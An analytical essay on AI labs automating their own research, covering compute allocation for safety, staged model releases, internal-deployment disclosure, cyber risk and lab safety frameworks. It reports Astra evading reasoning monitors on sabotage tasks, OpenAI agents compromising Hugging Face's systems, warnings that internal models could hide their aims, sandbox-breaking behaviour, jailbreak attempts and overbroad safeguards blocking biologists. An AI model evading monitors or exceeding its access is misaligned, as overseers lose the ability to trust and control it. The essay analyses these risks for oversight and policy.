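Recent surprises have favoured the faster forecasts. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. thezvi says METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. But Todd's forecast may go too far, because it extends one company's short, recent trend to the hardest parts of the job, where there is least evidence.

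New data won't necessarily bring these people to agree. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works. The same result can therefore fit opposite forecasts. Someone who thinks engineering limits research would see a jump in the amount of code as the start of an explosion in AI progress, while someone who thinks judgement is the limit would see a growing backlog of work that still depends on judgement.

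Outcomes that the two sides predict differently would be more useful evidence. If judgement limits progress, people should still be supplying nearly all the central ideas in 2027, and the capability index should rise only a little faster however many agents a lab runs. If AI progress speeds up further progress, AI's share of the ideas should grow and the index should rise by more each year. An evaluator would need to choose the list of ideas and the method of attributing them before seeing the model's results, because researchers tend to remember their own contributions best.

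A lab could test the compute argument by randomly assigning some research teams more chips and others more agents, then comparing what they achieve over several months. None of the labs has reported such an experiment. In November McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed. Unless that analysis reports how much experiment compute and staff have grown since October 2025, nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effect of Claude from the effect of the company's spending.

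## Dividing compute between research, safety and customers

A lab can use the same chips to serve customers or to do capability or safety research, so giving more to one use leaves less for the others until new chips arrive. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, Tom's Hardware reported, so it has little to spare. If it gives safety research more compute, it has to give up either sales or progress towards its next model.

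### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to estimate where the money went.

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
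| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Spending on paying customers more than doubled, but its share fell because spending on research grew about fivefold. The 27% is a maximum because it comes from Anthropic's cost of revenue, which can include expenses other than compute. The $5.93 billion covers research, including safety research, and the company's own use of Claude. The prospectus does not give a separate figure for safety research.

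### How much goes to safety

Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate and points out that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips.

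If the same 6% applied to the first half of the year, Anthropic spent roughly $360 million on compute for safety, or 4% of its total compute bill. One week in July may not be typical, though, and the economist Li Gan adds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. For comparison, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Their figure covers salaries as well as chips, but the gap is too large for that difference alone to explain.

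Anthropic's 6% is the only current figure Gan cites for the share a lab gives to safety. For OpenAI, Gan could cite only estimates that research and development as a whole took about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The White House Accord doesn't set a minimum for safety.

Outsiders have tried to fill the gap by counting publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) collected the titles of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and used a language model to judge whether each was about safety. Publication counts are a poor guide to compute, because a paper that took one person a week counts as much as one that took thousands of chips. Labs also have commercial reasons to keep their capability research secret, which makes safety's share of research look larger than it is.

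In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for superintelligence alignment over the next four years. Superintelligence alignment means getting a superintelligent system to do what people intend. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this work in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never delivered the 20%.

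Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of its total, because the pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, and a fifth of that is about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts it had in 2025. The share would be higher if OpenAI had also counted capacity ordered but not yet received.

### How Gan's model works

Gan's paper asks where a lab should find more compute for safety. It models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can take over a lab's coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. During this period the lab divides its compute between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i, for inference):

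x + s + i = 1

Gan starts with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. With that split, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, at a rate of

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and xK is the part used for capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F, which rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. The elasticity, ε, is how strongly the pace responds to research compute. Gan assumes ε is 1/2, so the pace is proportional to the square root of research compute. Halving research's share therefore cuts the pace to about 71% of what it would have been.

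At 71% of the pace, 18 months of work would take about 25.5 months if compute stayed the same. But the slowed lab has more chips at each later stage than it would have had on the original schedule, so it finishes after 22.1 months, only 4.1 months late.

Gan represents danger as a hazard, the monthly chance that people permanently lose control of AI if they haven't lost it already:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

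The term h(F) covers the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which adds up month by month. k(F) covers the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how much capability increases, not on how long that takes. S is the lab's safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves all later hazard.

Half of the lab's initial rate of safety learning comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% raises the overall rate by only about a fifth.

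### Who should give up the chips

A regulator in the model tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe under two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no stage of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

Moving chips to safety work from capability research, rather than from customers, delays each stage of capability. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each stage, but the lab also spends longer at each stage, which adds some danger. In Gan's baseline the benefit outweighs the added danger, and a chip taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

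Delay also costs customers something, and how much depends on what happens to research's chips at the end of the period, when the lab no longer needs them for capability research. If those chips can serve customers, the customers' share jumps to 95% of compute, and each month of delay postpones that jump. If the chips can't serve customers, delay costs them only the wait for better models. Gan's figures for moving one percentage point of compute into safety work out as follows:

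| Source of the compute | Services customers lose | Hazard removed per unit of lost services (customers = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.26% | 100 |
| Research, if its chips can serve customers afterwards | 2.11% | 74 |
| Research, if they can't | 1.18% | 133 |

Taking compute from customers is therefore cheaper than taking it from research only if customers can use the compute that research frees up. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the period ends. Anthropic's shared pool of chips and unmet demand suggest that its customers could use that compute, but the company warns in its prospectus that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

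The best source of safety compute also depends on how much of it the regulator wants. As customers lose chips, each remaining chip becomes more valuable to them. Once the permitted loss of services passes about 30%, taking chips from research sacrifices less value than taking them from customers, even if customers can use everything that research releases.

### What the 75% and 51% mean

Gan's baseline gives a 75% probability of catastrophe if the lab keeps its original compute split. Using more compute for safety lowers that probability, especially if the lab does so early.

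| Plan | Research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers pay, one change of shares | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Customers pay, up to eleven changes | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |

Early safety work helps more than later work because it reduces all the risk still to come. It also takes less away from customers, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that point.

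These probabilities are assumptions rather than estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the group also judged that stricter safety rules would cut the probability to 40%. Gan treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and the fall to 51% is based on it. Gan also runs a case that starts at 25%, where the same approach cuts the probability to 14%. The approach removes about half of the total hazard in both cases, so someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks catastrophe much less likely should still expect a similar proportional reduction in hazard.

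That proportion depends on how well safety research is assumed to work. If the pause would cut the probability of catastrophe only to 50%, the best customer-funded plan cuts it to 58%. Gan's baseline assumes that what researchers learn from weaker models works equally well on stronger ones, which favours early spending. It also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a variant where half the protection from early knowledge is gone by the end, the original split gives an 87% probability of catastrophe, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 77%.

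In the baseline, the timing of safety compute matters much more than whether it comes from research or customers. Using more of it early lowers the probability by nearly 7 points compared with constant shares. Letting the lab cut research as well as customers' compute lowers it by less than 1 further point, even when customers can't use the chips freed from research. The source of the compute matters more for a lab that already uses most of its compute for research.

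### Why Anthropic's accounts point to research

If a lab puts 50% of its compute into research, taking away one percentage point cuts its research compute by a fiftieth and delays the end of the period by 0.11 months. At 65%, the same cut is a smaller share of research compute, and the delay is 0.09 months. Gan finds that above a research share of about 64%, taking compute from research delays the end of the period less than taking it from customers, however many of the research chips customers could use.

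According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. But excluding free users as well lowers the share to 66%, and subtracting 6% of that for safety leaves about 62%, just under the 64% threshold for that conclusion. The true share could be higher, because the 66% is a minimum, or lower, because it includes Anthropic's everyday use of Claude. Gan accepts that it may be below 64%.

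The answer can also change from year to year. The share outside paying customers was at least 62% in 2025, which would have made customers the cheaper source if they could use the chips. OpenAI's research share seems to have moved the other way between 2024 and 2025. A permanent rule specifying the source of safety compute could be out of date within a year.

Gan also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the exact share. Customers would pay to use the chips that Anthropic keeps for research, so Anthropic must value using them for research at more than the revenue it gives up. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which a regulator has less reason to care about. A regulator who also counts the risk of catastrophe would value capability research less than Anthropic does, and would take chips away from it. This argument is more convincing than the calculation from shares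 because it relies only on Anthropic being short of compute.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic would have needed another $360 million of chips to double its safety compute in the first half of 2026. Paying customers brought in about $6.80 for each dollar of compute that served them, so taking the chips from customers would have cost around $2.4 billion, or 15% of revenue. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because Anthropic could have dropped its least profitable work first. Taking the chips from capability research instead would have cut compute for that research by about 6% and, using Gan's elasticity, slowed it by about 3%.

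### Where the model is weakest

Gan models a single lab with no aims of its own, and represents its rivals only by the 12-month limit on delays. A real lab that slowed its research would worry about losing its lead long before 12 months had passed. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic won't slow down alone. Without a rule that also binds its competitors, research is therefore the source it is least likely to take safety compute from, even though doing so appears to require the smallest sacrifice.

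The model also leaves out how customers help fund compute. In the model, new chips arrive on schedule whatever the lab earns, but Anthropic has to earn the money for its chips, and customers it turned away could go to a rival. Including this would probably strengthen the case for taking compute from research.

The results also depend on two numbers that Gan assumed. The first is the elasticity of research with respect to compute. If it is below 0.31, the compute should come from research regardless of what customers can use. If it is above 0.85, the compute should come from customers even when they can't use what research releases. The second is how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan notes that short-run data on demand for language models suggest that this value falls much faster than the baseline assumes, which would favour taking compute from research.

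A more practical difficulty is that some safety work also advances capability. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. A regulator who had to fix the shares without knowing about this overlap could face a probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than one who knew. Not knowing how productive safety research was made almost no difference by comparison, because the best affordable split stayed nearly the same. A regulator with a limited budget for investigation should therefore start by finding out how much of a lab's safety work also improves its models.

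The share of compute that a lab uses for safety is hard to audit. According to Gan, cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but safety research and capability research both involve training. AI agents make the accounting harder. In August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitoring system checked every action before an agent carried it out. The company could reasonably count the chips that run the monitor as safety compute or as ordinary compute for running agents, so its safety share could change without any change in its research.

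IFP, a think tank, suggests setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. Under its proposal, incentives would encourage a lab that crossed one to move compute and staff from that work to customers and new applications, or to research that makes automation safer. But a lab could appear to comply by renaming the project. An auditor who noticed might be unable to publish the evidence, as ETV Bharat's report on the redactions in METR's review of Anthropic suggests.

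### What a board or regulator should ask to see

A single percentage for safety is easy to publish and easy to misread. A board or regulator could ask a lab for records that would be harder to dress up:

- Chip-hours each quarter for paying customers, free users, internal use, capability research and safety research, with idle chips listed separately. Chip-hours are better than dollars because the lab pays different prices for similar chips.
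- A written rule for what counts as safety, fixed before the quarter begins, with a separate category for work that serves both purposes. Someone outside the research teams should check the largest projects in that category.
- The base and date for any pledge. "20% of our compute" should mean 20% of what the lab is running each quarter, not of what it had when it made the promise.
- Every request for compute that safety researchers made, how long they waited and what they received.
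- A costed plan for doubling safety compute within a month, including which projects would lose chips and how many of the training chips could serve customers.
- What the safety compute achieved, such as a dangerous behaviour that a new method reduced, with the test results before and after.

Directors can ask for all of this now. The record of compute requests is the easiest to start with, because nobody has to define safety research for the whole company first. It would also have shown OpenAI's directors, well before the team broke up, whether the company was keeping its 2023 pledge.

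## Deciding who may use a new model, and when

A lab that is short of chips has to ration access to its newest model. Another reason to limit access is the risk of misuse. A model that finds security flaws for a hospital can also find them for a criminal gang, and a lab can't undo some kinds of release. Labs therefore often widen access in stages.

### The stages of release

A lab usually uses a new model internally first, and outside evaluators may then test it. In a restricted release, the lab offers the model only to approved customers or for approved uses. In a general release, anyone can use it, but it still runs on computers that the lab or its cloud partners control. Some labs also publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough chips can run and modify a copy.

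| Stage | What it adds | Added risk | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the lab | Faster research; early warning of faults | Errors or sabotage in code, training data and later models | It can stop using the model, but must find and remove any damage |
| Access for evaluators | Test results from people who don't sell the model | Leaks; harm from dangerous tests | It can end access, but not recall what evaluators learned |
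| Restricted release | A head start for defenders and some researchers | Misuse or theft through an approved customer | Mostly |
| General release | Wide benefits, revenue and public scrutiny | Misuse by people who get round the safeguards | It can withdraw the model, but not the answers users have saved |
| Published weights | Anyone can study, adapt and run the model privately | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can monitor them all | No |

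A lab can suspend access to a model it hosts, but not to one whose weights it has published. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and later restored it, according to notices on its June 2026 announcement of the two models.

### Why internal use matters most

A lab that plans to automate research can benefit from its best model without releasing it. The model can write training code, produce training data and test other models, but its mistakes can carry over into its successors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, warns that an internal model could exploit its access to weights and training systems while hiding its aims. It also warns that a few insiders could gain control of very powerful AI without outside oversight.

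The same report defined internal deployment as use only by the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model used for "privileged" work, such as AI research, training or safety testing, even if customers can use it too. This definition suits automated research better, because the older one would exclude publicly available tools such as OpenAI's Codex.

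Customers and journalists find faults in public models, but only staff and a few invited evaluators see what a model does inside a lab.

Internal use can also harm outsiders directly, because labs sometimes run models without the safeguards that customers get. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that later tests suggest the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented this. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident.

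OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules. In August it paused internal work on its new model, Astra, wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. By September a model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

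These monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, but the drop in flags is weak evidence on its own because Astra is also better at avoiding them.

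### What labs should disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose questions for labs about their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would start with four that give outsiders a lot of information at little cost to the lab:

- Which worrying behaviours does the lab monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
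- Which safety measures apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The share of changes that experts review is especially useful for judging a plan to automate research, because that share will probably fall as AI takes over the work. How experts review the changes matters just as much, since an expert who approves hundreds a day can't examine any of them closely.

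Some answers would reveal trade secrets. For example, competitors could learn of a new training run months before release from a change in how a lab divides its compute. Details of safeguards could also help attackers or a misaligned model. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or independent evaluators in confidence. A lab could report compute as relative figures, or wait a short time before saying which model family an internal model belongs to. Figures that might provoke competitors to race should go only to people bound by confidentiality.

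This is a sensible way to protect methods, but the public then has to rely on whoever sees the full version, as with METR's redacted review of Anthropic. Confidential reporting also protects a lab from embarrassment, which is a much weaker reason for secrecy.

Charnock and colleagues want a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. California already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York's law provides for them too. OpenAI's agent use would roughly quadruple between quarterly reports if it kept growing at the rate it did from May to October. The definition of a "significant change", which would trigger an earlier report, is therefore very important, but the paper leaves most of it to future work.

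The paper also concedes that outsiders can't easily verify these reports. It argues that labs have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That should deter false statements, but a vague report creates much less risk for the lab.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot decided

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said it would offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It released a public version less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

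Anthropic sells that generation as two products built on one model. Fable 5 is available to everyone, but separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners without the hacking restrictions. It keeps records of all use of both products for 30 days so it can investigate attacks.

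Anthropic said it had deliberately made Fable's safeguards too broad so that it could release the model sooner. The safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affect some users, such as biologists, who might trigger them all day, much more than others, such as novelists. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak (a general method of defeating the safeguards) in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

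Anthropic has since loosened the restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that November's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. Organisations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences.

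OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a "critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, saying its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It gave a small group of testers the advanced cyber capabilities first, with other defenders to follow.

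In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get round its training, up from 59% for its predecessor. Real attempts aren't independent, but if they were, an 8.5% chance of success on each would give an attacker about even odds of succeeding at least once in eight tries. OpenAI also uses classifiers and stricter limits on suspicious accounts, but these work only while it controls access to the model.

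Moonshot, a Chinese lab, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and so give up control over who could use it. It therefore tried to make the model less capable of hacking first. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, it removed cyber-related material from the model's training. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

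The filtering lowered the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The Next Web reported that the previous model scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the kind of material Moonshot left out. Moonshot's standard is also relative, so each time a closed model such as Astra advances the frontier, Moonshot could publish a more dangerous model and still meet the standard.

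### The cryptography findings

Labs also have to decide what to publish about a model's discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack cut the estimated work needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. Publication worked well here because no production system relied on HAWK.

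In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

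Withholding these details makes sense because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no software update can fix them. Organisations have to replace the affected cryptography, and even Anthropic and OpenAI expect their migration to last into the first half of 2027. Anthropic did publish separate papers on 30 November about the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. It said those results have no practical consequences for today's security systems, in a statement that thezvi quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

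*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked both labs to suspend their cryptography research. The joint statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week against slowing such research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) favours careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Cryptographers also learn which systems to trust by trying to break them.

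The labs' experience partly supports Goldwasser, since two competitors found weaknesses separately within months. But both have some of the world's strongest models, so this doesn't show how soon a weaker lab could do the same. Secrecy also depends on security. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that both labs' defences can stop ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. If so, continued research warns defenders earlier but also creates more for spies to steal.

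In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green gave another reason to continue, in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes. He argued that the world is already replacing its older cryptography, so this is a good time to find out which replacements are weak. That argument is strongest for systems like HAWK that few people use yet.

### Wide release or restriction

The best argument for wide release is that far more organisations need defending than any lab can approve one by one. Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations and found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, according to ITWeb. Most hospitals and water companies will not be among those first 200 partners. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

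Older models are an imperfect substitute. Mozilla had already used several Claude models to secure its Firefox browser, but found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery results. As a compromise, Anthropic lets business customers outside the verification programme scan their code with Mythos 5.2 through a security product, which gives them the defensive benefit without open-ended use of the model.

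Restriction also delays benefits outside security. Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its drug design work about tenfold, while Fable 5 passed most biology questions to a weaker model. Published weights also let researchers study the model itself, and a company can't cut off their access.

The case for restricting a model is that people may misuse it and that some mistakes are hard to reverse. If a lab restricts a model for three months too long, people lose three months of benefits, but it can't undo the mistake of publishing dangerous weights. This is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence before publishing weights than before a hosted release. It doesn't justify indefinite restriction, because once attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere, making defenders wait leaves them less safe.

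### Scarce chips and the advantage of keeping the best model

Some limits on access exist mainly because computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic at first included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, and planned to charge extra after that until it had enough capacity. Safeguards also use chips. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored, according to Mink in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. At that rate, a fixed number of chips can serve about a sixth fewer requests. Limits caused by scarcity should ease when new chips arrive, but easing a safety limit should depend on better safeguards or new evidence about the risk.

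A lab also gains by using a model before its competitors can. Mink argues that the advantages of early access and large budgets for running agents could compound if the agents help build the next model, but notes that nobody has measured the effect. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time holds, a lab that keeps each model to itself for three months has agents that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as publicly available agents can.

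Safety rules can widen that gap. The newsletter Natural20 reports that Fable 5 launched with safeguards against some work on building frontier models, such as setting up pretraining systems. Limiting this work could slow the spread of automated AI research, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors. We can't tell from the restriction alone which reason mattered more.

Labs also have a financial reason to release models widely, because a model that few customers can use earns little. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to reassure governments about risk while convincing investors that they are growing fast. So far, the pressure to earn revenue has helped bring their strongest public models out within weeks or months. If a lab kept its best model to itself for a year and relied on sales of older ones, that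 would be a strong sign that it valued the research the model could do more than the revenue it could bring in.

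## Setting the safety conditions for further scaling

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a set of rules for when dangerous capabilities require safeguards or a halt. These rules come closest to a promise about when a lab would stop making its models more capable, but the labs can rewrite them.

### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. The lab tests its models to see how close they are to each threshold. When a model reaches one, the lab has to add safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on who can use the model. Someone then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, there should be a consequence, such as a delayed release or a pause in training.

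OpenAI applied its *Preparedness Framework* to GPT-6 Astra. It restricted internal work on the model when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and it released Astra only after judging the model's safeguards strong enough.

### The rules on automating AI research

Labs are trying to build models that can automate research, so they have to set a warning threshold for a capability they want. This differs from weapons-making, which labs would rather their models never became good at.

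The current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Critical": one sign is AI progress at five times the earlier pace for several months | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or automation has plausibly doubled the pace of progress | AI has substantially accelerated progress; a higher level covers AI that can replace any team improving AI at Google |
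| Safeguards | Left unspecified in April 2025 | Security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports | Stronger security; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Who decides | Staff, with possible review by an advisory group and oversight by a board committee | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
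| If safeguards fall short | OpenAI says it will slow or stop | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations | Release and high-risk internal use wait; training can continue if security is adequate |

OpenAI's threshold allows the most progress before it triggers. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first, which would take about seven months at five times the usual pace. The essay also criticizes OpenAI for never defining "several months" and for having no outside evaluators for self-improvement when it assessed GPT-5.5.

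The essay would instead require a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. If that means two months of full-time work, or about 340 hours, METR's recent trend would reach it around the end of 2027, shortly before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. An outside body could check whether a model had passed this limit, though a lab could dispute how long the tasks would take a person.

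Anthropic's twofold threshold may be much closer. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic's pace of progress has already doubled, mostly because of AI. The threshold may still not have been met, because Anthropic compares its pace with the fastest sustained progress it made without much help from AI, while METR's baseline may have been unusually slow. The threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A director could ask for Anthropic's own calculation, including the baseline it chose.

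Google DeepMind's lower threshold requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", so a model could do a lot of research before it meets the threshold. Alert thresholds are meant to give earlier warning. Google's rule is stricter about internal use, and it treats automating AI research as high-risk. Before Google can use a model over the threshold for that work, it needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

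### What changed in 2026

According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's original policy required it to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that requirement in February. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reports. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

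The company now promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has a model over the AI research threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until it matches their protections.

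Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its managers.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, lists the commitments that don't depend on what competitors do. They include keeping existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and describing how Anthropic monitors its models. Anthropic also began publishing risk reports every three to six months. Outsiders therefore get more information than before, but less assurance that Anthropic will act on it.

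According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Whether it did is arguable, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but people who relied on the old promise no longer can.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old AI research threshold. It replaced the policy two weeks later. In July it clarified that the new threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. This fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but a lab that redefines a threshold as its models approach it should also publish whether they would have crossed the old one.

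OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025, saying it might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Its 2026 changes mostly tightened them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI also said that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

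In April, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds with lighter requirements and raised its recommended security for several kinds of misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, describes these changes as an improvement but the new governance section as thin.

On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity alone would be a poor basis because it misses gains from the later stages of training.

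### Why Pachocki thinks safety should limit scaling

Altman and Brockman want the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Pachocki had explained why in *An Alien Mind* in September.

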